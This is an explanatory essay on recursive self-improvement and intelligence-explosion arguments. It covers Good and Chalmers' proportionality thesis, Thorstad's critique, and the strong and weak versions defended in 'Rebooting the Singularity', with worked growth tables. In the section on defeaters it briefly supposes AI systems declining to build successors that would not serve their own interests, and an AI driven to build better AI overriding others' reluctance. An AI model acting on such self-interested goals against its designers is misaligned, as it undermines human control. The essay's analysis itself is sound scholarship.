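# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: the strong and weak versions, and Thorstad's critique

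## What are recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. This process might drive an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability to far above the human level. In philosophy, the singularity hypothesis is the claim that such an explosion will happen.

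The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades nobody knew how to build the machines it described. Today the leading AI companies use their systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and they talk about handing over more of this work. So few people now doubt that AI can help improve AI. People disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next one, and for how long.

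### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument from which most later discussion starts. Good needed only two sentences for it. Spelled out more fully, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
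3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any human.
4. Humans designed the first such machine. A better designer should therefore be able to design something better than that machine.
5. The new machine is a better designer again, so it produces a better machine in its turn, and so on.
6. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

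Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this proviso. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. His guess that it would contain a great deal of artificial neural circuitry was a good one. He declined to guess what principles later machines would devise.

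Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, and step 4 assumes little more than that humans have not already designed the best possible machine. But the earlier steps do not guarantee the repetition in step 5, which Good left implicit, as Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the missing assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

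That could turn out to be false. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. Every machine in this series builds a better one, and the series never ends, yet the gains compound to about 21 percent in total. For an explosion to occur, the gains also have to stay large.

### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

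In its narrow sense, recursive self-improvement means a program rewriting itself. AI researchers pursued this early on, with disappointing results. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, recalled that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, a pioneering program of the 1950s, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program that discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields, could not find good ones for its own operation. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described a theoretical design for a self-improving program, the "Gödel machine", but Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented it and that doing so faced large practical obstacles.

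The broad sense is now the usual one. Ord applies the term to any loop in which AI contributes to AI research, whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether a system edits its own files or builds a new one. AI might, for example, design better chips for existing factories, cut the cost of training the next model, or improve the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory. These routes differ enormously in generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes. Ord estimates that a better harness can take seconds and a better training process months, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

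Some researchers define recursive self-improvement more strictly, because a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving AI. A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, reserves the term for cases where the mechanism that produces the improvements itself improves. Peter Sunehag (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *From Grind to Grasp*, is even stricter and requires each successor to be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. This must continue from one generation to the next.

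Under the broad definition, a self-improvement loop can exist without an explosion, and Ord deliberately counts loops whose gains soon stop. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness while its model stays fixed will probably find some improvements and then run out, since the harness is only a small part of what makes the system capable.

Faster progress does not show that the loop is feeding itself in Sunehag's strict sense. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce, human and machine together, triples each time. Successive improvements then take 12 months, 8 months and a little over 5 months, so progress speeds up even though the problem is getting harder. If the workforce stops growing, the next improvement takes twice as long as the one before. So when an AI company reports that its models now arrive more quickly, one also has to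 know where the extra work came from and whether the better models will keep supplying more of it.

### Four kinds of growth

Whether the steps stay large and how fast they come are questions about growth. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 0.5 every year | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
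| Exponential: doubles every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |
| Logistic: levels off at 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |

Whether growth counts as accelerating depends on how you measure it. In his critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two measures. The absolute rate is the amount added per unit of time, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. The relative rate is the percentage added per unit of time, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because the amount added each year keeps increasing, but its relative rate is constant. Someone who says that AI's relative growth rate will keep rising is therefore predicting faster than exponential growth.

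Thorstad thinks that exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an explosion. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would still take twenty years. These figures are right, but they depend on the chosen rates as much as on the shape of the curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but that time can be short. If intelligence doubled every three months, it would rise a thousandfold in two and a half years.

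Hyperbolic growth does that, and Solomonoff explained how AI might cause it. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubled workforce would halve the cost in two years instead. Cheaper computing would buy still more artificial researchers, who would shorten the halving time again. In the simplest version, which Ord retells, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, as in the third row of the table.

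Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Solomonoff warned that an infinity in an equation usually means the equation is no longer valid. Under one set of assumptions, his model reached infinity after about eleven years. He considered that too high, but thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in that time was very likely. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly defends models that reach infinity by arguing that a curve can fit the facts well until some factor left out of the model takes over. Ord adds that because a hyperbola rises mostly in a short final stretch, it might be accurate for only a brief period and still cover a very wide range of capabilities.

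The bottom row of the table shows a problem for forecasters. In year 3, the exponential quantity is 2.8 and the logistic one is 2.7, a difference too small for any actual measurement of AI progress to detect. By year 20, they differ by a factor of 100.

Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the population infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

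So a steep curve today is weak evidence for or against a thousandfold rise later, because it doesn't show where growth will level off. Ord allows that AI capability might climb many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it does.

### What a singularity hypothesis has to specify

Thorstad takes a three-part form for singularity hypotheses from Eden and colleagues (2012), *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea. Such a hypothesis consists of a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history.

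Thorstad takes the quantity that grows to be the general intelligence of artificial agents, and grants for the sake of argument that this notion makes sense. Solomonoff's doublings are of computing power per dollar, and Chalmers uses a separate term, "speed explosion", for the runaway process in which faster machines design still faster ones. More speed need not mean more intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. In several recent models, the quantity is efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. Ord remarks that these models really describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion.

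Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale. Counting doublings instead of levels turns the exponential row of the table into a straight line, with one doubling by year 2, two by year 4 and ten by year 20, although only the units have changed. Chalmers concedes that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. He therefore asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgements about which systems are far more intelligent than others.

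Thorstad stresses that the hypothesis requires accelerating growth to continue until it produces the break in history, so a short burst would not be enough.

The singularity hypothesis is named after this break. Vinge used the word "singularity" in a 1983 article, and in 1993 he explained it as a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware progress would level off and there would be no runaway. Opinions differ on how much intelligence the break requires, but most advocates set a very high minimum. Chalmers speaks of machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad reports that others have put the minimum at 100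 to 1,000 times the human level.

Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had mostly left this subject to internet forums and popular books. His paper and the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to change that. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be quick, and gave hyperbolic growth as one model of it.

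Thorstad's paper accepts that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes Chalmers and Bostrom's assumptions about growth after that. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, replies in defence of the intelligence explosion hypothesis. It splits the hypothesis into a strong and a weak version, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

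## How does Chalmers argue for an intelligence explosion, and does the argument hold?

Chalmers published his argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and the 2016 text listed under his name is a reprint of that article in a book. He set out Good's reasoning in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. This only partly worked. The journal ran 26 commentaries on the article, and in his 2012 reply Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics among them and found that only three had engaged with the premises in detail.

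### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do. For him it means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, so nothing that existed in 2010 qualified. "AI+" is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

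1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean within the sum of these periods. He deliberately chose cautious figures. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040 but thought it more likely than not by 2100, and he considered "within years" a reasonable guess for the later steps.

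Every line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers chose this narrower definition because counting everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater would make the conclusion almost trivial.

Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate design should be able to do it faster. One objection to the second reason is that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but everyone who wonders about it lives on one of them, so the fact that it evolved here may tell us little about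 how hard it is to produce. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom tried to answer this objection, and concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly unlikely to evolve on an Earth-like planet. Chalmers sympathised with their reasoning in 2012, but he had enough doubts to rest his case for human-level AI mainly on brain simulation, with evolution as secondary support.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is brain simulation on its own, because making a simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Chalmers needs only a modest extension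 here, enough to exceed the intelligence of the most intelligent human.

Thorstad's quarrel is with the last step, from AI+ to AI++.

### The induction

For this step Chalmers uses mathematical induction, which shows that something holds at the start of a series and that each member passes it on to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, whether human or machine. Call the gap in intelligence between them δ (delta). One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap between them is at least δ. For every later generation, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Then:

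1. If any AI+ exists, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever AIₙ exists, AIₙ₊₁ will exist too, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, it eventually contains an AI++.
4. So if AI+ exists, AI++ will exist, absent defeaters.

The existence of AI₁ follows from the definitions, but the claim that each system will have a successor requires a further assumption. Chalmers assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can make something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have made. Since AI₁'s creator could make AI₁, this assumption implies that AI₁ can make a system at least δ above its own level. That system is AI₂, and the same reasoning gives AI₃.

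This assumption rests on Chalmers' proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence, or at least increases of a certain sort, "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to ...". In 2012 he restated it as the claim that, among systems of a certain class, raising a designer's intelligence by δ raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by δ.

Without the thesis, the gains can shrink, as in Chalmers' own series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the argument at this point, noting that a series of exponentially shrinking increases converges on a limit. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later raised the same problem in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

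Chalmers replied to McDermott that the definitions already exclude such a series, because they require every step to be at least δ. This keeps the argument valid, but a definition cannot guarantee that anything satisfies it. If AIₙ cannot produce a successor that improves on it by at least δ, we might see the shrinking series McDermott describes. The argument's main premise is therefore as uncertain as before.

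### How much the thesis matters

Suppose each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, on some scale where percentages make sense. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value. It passes 100 times that value in the 49th generation and 1,000 times in the 73rd.

This treats δ as a ratio, which Chalmers later allows, but he introduces it as a difference. With a difference, the result changes greatly. If the first system scores 100 and each generation adds 10 points, a thousandfold gain takes 9,990 generations.

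The table keeps the ratio and lets the gains shrink.

| Each gain compared with the last | Level that intelligence approaches | Generations to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 10, 10, 10 percent | no limit | 73 |
| 99 percent as large: 10, 9.9, 9.8 percent | about 17,300 times the start | 125 |
| 90 percent as large: 10, 9, 8.1 percent | about 2.65 times the start | never |
| 50 percent as large: 10, 5, 2.5 percent | about 1.21 times the start | never |

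The proportionality thesis is strictly true only in the top row. If each gain is 99 percent as large as the last, intelligence still rises a thousandfold, but takes longer to do so. If each gain is 90 percent as large, intelligence does not triple. With a starting gain of 10 percent, intelligence never reaches a thousand times its starting level if gains shrink by more than about 1.4 percent per generation.

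Critics and defenders both need an estimate of how fast the gains shrink, because returns could diminish and still allow an explosion, or diminish slowly at first and still prevent one. Chalmers' argument does not supply that estimate.

The induction is also over generations, not years. Suppose intelligence rises by 10 percent each generation, as the thesis requires, and the first generation takes a year. If every generation takes a year, the thousandfold gain takes 73 years. If each takes 10 percent longer than the one before, it takes more than 10,000 years. If each takes 10 percent less time, it takes just under ten. Harder research problems could therefore prevent an explosion by making each step slower, even if no step gets smaller.

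Chalmers acknowledges that his induction leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds a premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so the later steps should take much less time than the step from humans to AI+. In his most dramatic case, each of Solomonoff's ever-quicker doublings of speed also brings a 10 percent gain in intelligence, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. But the thousandfold gain in intelligence would take 73 generations, and by then the hardware would be running about 10²² times as fast as at the start. Chalmers accepts that physics prevents such a series from continuing indefinitely.

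Timing also matters to an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting because human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, and cultures keep developing. Chalmers answered that the Flynn effect would add only 90 points in 300 years, which gets people to AI+ at best, and that his own conclusion includes a deadline. It does, but the deadline for the final step depends on the premise about fast hardware, not on the induction.

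### Doing without a single measure of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing we could compare between a human and an arbitrary machine. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not mention intelligence.

This version assumes some ability, G, that amplifies itself. If one designer has 10 percent more G than another, it must be able to create systems with at least 10 percent more G than the other can. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate. People must also be able to build a machine with more G than they have. If that first machine has δ times the G of its human makers, it can create a successor with at least δ times its own G, and so on.

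An explosion in programming ability alone would matter little to most people, so Chalmers adds an ability H that they do care about, such as scientific reasoning. He assumes that a large enough rise in G always brings a given rise in H. This link can be much looser than the one that keeps G growing. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, and G grows by 10 percent per generation, the process has to continue for 73 generations instead of the 49 needed for a hundredfold rise in G.

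Chalmers also allows the link to be indirect. He says it isn't very plausible that better designers are happier, but somewhat more plausible that they can create happier systems. The links need to hold only within some type of system that designers can keep building, not among all possible minds.

The second version makes the argument more flexible, but it also gives its defenders more to prove. Someone who predicts an explosion in scientific ability, military ability and wisdom has to show three separate correlations, and Chalmers expects wisdom to follow less closely than the ability to calculate. Correlations found among humans also may not hold among machines.

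This version keeps the proportionality thesis as the requirement that G amplify itself, and whether G does so still depends on the measure used. Samuel Alexander's paper *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the size of the computable ordinals (a kind of infinite number) that they know. If a designer knows its creation's code and knows that the creation's mathematical beliefs are true, then the creation is less intelligent than its designer by this measure, and an explosion could not begin. Two designers might avoid this result if each contributed a part and kept that part's code secret from the other.

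Chalmers would presumably reject the measure. In 2012 he answered a related argument from the logician Selmer Bringsjord that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same computational class, so there is plenty of room for more intelligence within it.

### What could prevent the explosion

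Chalmers argues that an explosion needs an ability that amplifies itself, other important abilities that rise with it, and systems that actually use their abilities. He looks for possible failures at each of these points, but only a failure to use abilities counts as a defeater. If no ability amplifies itself, one of the argument's premises is false, but every premise can still be true if AI+ could build AI++ and somebody forbids it.

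Chalmers calls failures of self-amplification structural obstacles, and he considers three. The first is that humans may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He finds this unlikely, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only recently reached that limit. The second is that higher levels may exist, but humans can't build anything that reaches them. He responds by citing his earlier case for AI and AI+. The third, which he considers the most serious, is that returns may diminish after a promising start.

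A process of small improvements could also get stuck on a local peak, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many routes upward, and that an intelligent designer can spot a promising design quite different from the current one and move straight to it. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't tell us how large the gains along those routes are.

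Correlation obstacles arise if the self-amplifying ability grows without other abilities growing too. Machines might become superb programmers but remain poor at solving social problems or making peace. Chalmers leaves open how far this would happen, but suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make the result interesting.

Situational defeaters include wars, technological accidents and shortages. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature end because they exhaust some resource. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which could then find ways to use more. He admits that it is unclear whether a shortage blocks a capacity or shows that the capacity was never there. This distinction matters little to his argument and not at all to predicting what will happen, because a loop that runs out of chips stops either way.

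In 2010, Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. People might not want to build AI+, or might use laws, money or armies to prevent it. AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because another country would then be more likely to build it first.

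Chalmers also considers the reply that one AI+ with a strong desire to create better AI would be enough to overcome any such reluctance. He agrees this may be right if that system comes first, but says other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it comes later.

Chalmers concludes only that an intelligence explosion will happen if no defeaters prevent it, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. A successful worldwide ban on AI research would not refute this conclusion, but a steep enough decline in the gains from one generation of AI to the next would. The argument therefore still depends on his evidence for the proportionality thesis.

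### Turing and the average human

Chalmers offers very little support for this premise. He first says that a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of well over 10 percent. He then suggests that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had only relatively little more design ability than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed "nothing of importance".

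Thorstad points out that the remark about breakthroughs only restates the thesis, so the argument depends entirely on the appeal to Turing. He calls this appeal the observational argument and makes two objections to it.

One problem is that Chalmers's comparison covers only one point in time. Thorstad does not dispute that small differences between designers once produced large differences between machines, but he denies that this will remain true through a long process of self-improvement. Chalmers also picked the point most favourable to his argument, the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries or run into shortages.

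I think this objection succeeds and can be extended. Turing and his average contemporary faced the same unsolved problems, whereas each machine in Chalmers' series faces the problems its predecessors could not solve. Even if we could measure Turing's advantage in the 1930s exactly, we would not know how much an equal advantage would help seventy generations later.

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. The thesis is that more *intelligent* systems are proportionately better designers, but in the example, the small difference between Turing and the average human is in design ability. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer.

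Walsh had already accused believers in a singularity of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the charge in his reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Walsh's example was Chalmers' remark that once machine learning has produced an AI, "we" will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. The example is a poor one, because the remark comes from the case for AI+, where humans are still making the improvements. The charge applies much better to the proportionality thesis, which requires the machines to make them.

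Chalmers can reply that G need not be intelligence. If G is design ability itself, the thesis is that better designers create proportionately better designers. Thorstad anticipates this reply and argues that the example still fails, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, given that Turing designed a computer.

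Thorstad's point that cleverer people than Turing did not invent the computer is weaker evidence than he suggests. Turing had the right training and was working on the right problem, and two abilities can be closely correlated without one guaranteeing the other. But if training and opportunity explain much of what Turing achieved, then a small difference in ability does not explain it, and the example no longer supports Chalmers's argument.

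The example also lacks numbers. The thesis compares the percentage by which one designer exceeds another with the percentage by which their creations differ. Nobody has measured the gap between Turing and an average human on a suitable scale, and a comparison with "nothing of importance" does not yield a percentage. The example could show only that differences in output are sometimes large. The thesis needs measurements that were not possible in 2010: how much better one generation of AI is at AI research than the last, and how much the systems it helps to build improve on it in turn.

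A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. A superteacher is a teacher whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers called this one of the most interesting responses he had come across. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but few people would accept the conclusion.

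Chalmers offers two explanations of what goes wrong. Ordinary methods may never produce a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better teachers, partly because the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have, while an AI designer can change the architecture or add hardware. That difference removes one limit on the gains, but it does not establish that they will stay proportionate.

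Chalmers regarded the question as open. In his 2012 reply he expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, and said that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. This is slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, according to Awret's introduction to the symposium (2012), had argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers' reply to Aleksander deals with other points.

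### If the thesis holds for only some generations

Although Chalmers's thesis contains the word "always", his argument doesn't need it to hold for ever. He says we can restrict it to a certain class of systems, a particular value of δ, and a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. Gains of 10 percent per generation would multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000 over a hundred generations. The restricted thesis therefore avoids the objection that nothing can grow without limit. Thorstad's objection still applies, because it too concerns only whether the gains will last for many rounds, and 73 rounds count as many.

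If each generation were twice as intelligent as the last, a thousandfold gain would take ten generations, and the thesis would have to hold only ten times in a row. But if discoveries become harder because the easy ones have gone, the difficulty probably depends on how far AI has advanced and not on how many generations it took. Ten large steps would then be about as hard as 73 small ones.

In 2012 Chalmers argued that there is a lot of room for intelligence above the human level, because the space of possible computations is vast and it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it. He also expected more intelligent systems to find new methods as the old ones reached their limits. The argument about room is convincing, and an explosion does require that room, but each improvement could still be harder to make than the last.

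Suppose the thesis holds for 20 generations and fails after that. Twenty gains of 10 percent multiply intelligence by 6.7. If each later percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence levels off at about 16 times the starting level, well below the hundredfold or thousandfold increases that advocates of the singularity hypothesis usually have in mind. A 16-fold increase would still be an enormous change if it began at the level of the best human researchers.

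Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence itself stops rising early, machines could still become faster and more numerous. He asks readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs, if not mice.

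The example assumes a speed-up of more than 150 million times, because it fits five years of work into one second, and that is before counting the hundreds of geniuses. The Manhattan Project also had to enrich uranium and build reactors, which faster thinking could not have done in a second. In 2010 Chalmers had stipulated that more speed alone does not count as more intelligence, so this being might not qualify as AI++ in his original sense. By 2012 he acknowledged that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

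Still, the fallback does not depend on the proportionality thesis in the way the induction does. A large population of fast machines at about the level of the best human researchers could do a lot of research quickly, even if none built a mind far more capable than its own. This is close to the weak version that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend in *Rebooting the Singularity*.

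## What do the strong and the weak version each claim?

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to philosophers' recent criticisms of the singularity hypothesis. As they understand it, the hypothesis is that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This leaves open how rapid the progress would be and when it would end.

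They separate the weak version from the strong one and also defend the strong growth assumptions directly, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. Announcing the paper in July, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

Set beside Thorstad's description of his target, the distinction comes to roughly this (the wording is a reconstruction, not a quotation):

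- **Strong version:** AI's intelligence will quickly come to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude, because it will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to do so.
- **Weak version:** AI doing AI research will bring a period of progress fast enough to matter for safety, even if that progress does not keep accelerating.

### Four differences

The strong version claims that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow by "orders of magnitude", which makes sense only on a scale where one system can be a hundred times as intelligent as another. The weak version doesn't need such a scale. We can compare AI systems from before and after a burst of progress, and ask how long the same advance would have taken at the old pace. The weak version also allows for uneven advances, which could matter for safety on their own if they included superhuman hacking. Chan, Winter and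 colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

The strong and weak versions also differ about acceleration, though less than you might expect from their names. Both require the pace of progress to rise at least once, since otherwise AI research would just continue as before, but only the strong version requires it to keep rising.

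In the strong version, growth has to last until machines are far beyond any human. In the weak version, it can stop much sooner, provided that the systems produced by then are capable enough to be dangerous or arrive too quickly for people to prepare.

The strong version entails the weak one. If AI quickly rises to a thousand times the human level because AI systems are doing the research, there has been a period of progress fast enough to matter for safety. This inference depends on the word "quickly", which Thorstad includes in his summary of the hypothesis. Without it, Thorstad's slow exponential of 2 percent a year for almost 350 years could count as the strong version, although no year would look unusual. Hyperbolic growth can't stay slow like this. If the first doubling takes a century and the doubling time keeps halving, the tenth doubling takes about ten weeks.

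### A burst and a runaway

The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false, as two hypothetical trajectories show. Both start when AI matches the best human researchers, and in both, intelligence would have grown by 50 percent a year if progress had continued at its old pace.

In the burst, AI research makes five years' worth of progress in the first year. It then runs into difficulties and makes one year's worth in the second year, half a year's worth in the third, and so on. In the runaway, it makes two years' worth of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third.

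| End of year | Burst: progress so far, in years at the old pace | Burst: intelligence | Runaway: progress so far, in years at the old pace | Runaway: intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.6 times the start | 2 | 2.3 times the start |
| 2 | 6 | 11 times | 6 | 11 times |
| 3 | 6.5 | 14 times | 14 | 290 times |
| 4 | 6.75 | 15 times | 30 | 190,000 times |

The weak version is true in both cases, assuming that five years of progress in one year is enough to matter for safety. The strong version is true only in the runaway, where intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level early in the fourth year. In the burst, intelligence never exceeds about 17 times its starting level.

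At the end of the first year, though, the burst looks more explosive and gives people less time to react. A year later the two are level. Liu and colleagues note more generally that gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Someone living through the first year of either trajectory would have good evidence for the weak version but very little for the strong one.

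A third trajectory is harder to classify. Suppose the pace jumps to five times the old one and stays there. Intelligence rises a thousandfold in about three years and five months, but its percentage growth rate never increases after the first jump. Thorstad seems to count this as part of his target, since his paper describes the hypothesis as predicting "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth". In a later interview, he said that people typically mean growth faster than exponential, which would exclude it. For most purposes it belongs with the strong version, because someone who wants to know what happens to humanity will care much more that machines became a thousand times as intelligent than about the shape of the growth curve.

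### Where the main statements fall

Most well-known statements of the idea match neither version exactly. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances "into months or less". In a software-driven explosion, the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Surveys of AI researchers have asked about a different threshold, a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

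People often treat Bostrom's position as the strong version, partly because of his hyperbolic model. In that model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. But Bostrom classifies a takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long it lasts. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one takes months or years. A moderate takeoff could happen with intelligence growing at a constant percentage rate.

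| Statement | What grows | Must growth keep accelerating? | How long it takes or lasts | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machine intelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Human intelligence is "left far behind" |
| Chalmers | Intelligence, or an ability that amplifies itself | No, equal proportional steps are enough | Decades at most for the last step | As far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse |
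| Bostrom | Machine intelligence | No, but he offers a hyperbolic model | Minutes to years | Much smarter than the best humans in practically every field |
| Thorstad's target | General intelligence of artificial agents | Yes | Until there is a break in human history | Orders of magnitude above the average human |
| Software intelligence explosion, in Chan and colleagues | AI capability, through software alone | The pace must rise sharply, but need not keep rising | Months or less for years of advances | No fixed level |
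| Survey question | Technological progress | The pace must rise more than tenfold | Within five years | No fixed level |

Only the claim Thorstad criticizes includes continuing acceleration in its definition. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom require machines to become far more intelligent than humans, while the definitions in the last two rows require only speed, with different thresholds. The invented burst fits five years of advances into twelve months, so it arguably counts as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, but it falls short of the tenfold rise in the survey question.

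A definition based on speed needs a measure of a year's progress. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, better chips multiply it by about 1.5, higher spending on chips by about 2.5, and better algorithms by about 3.

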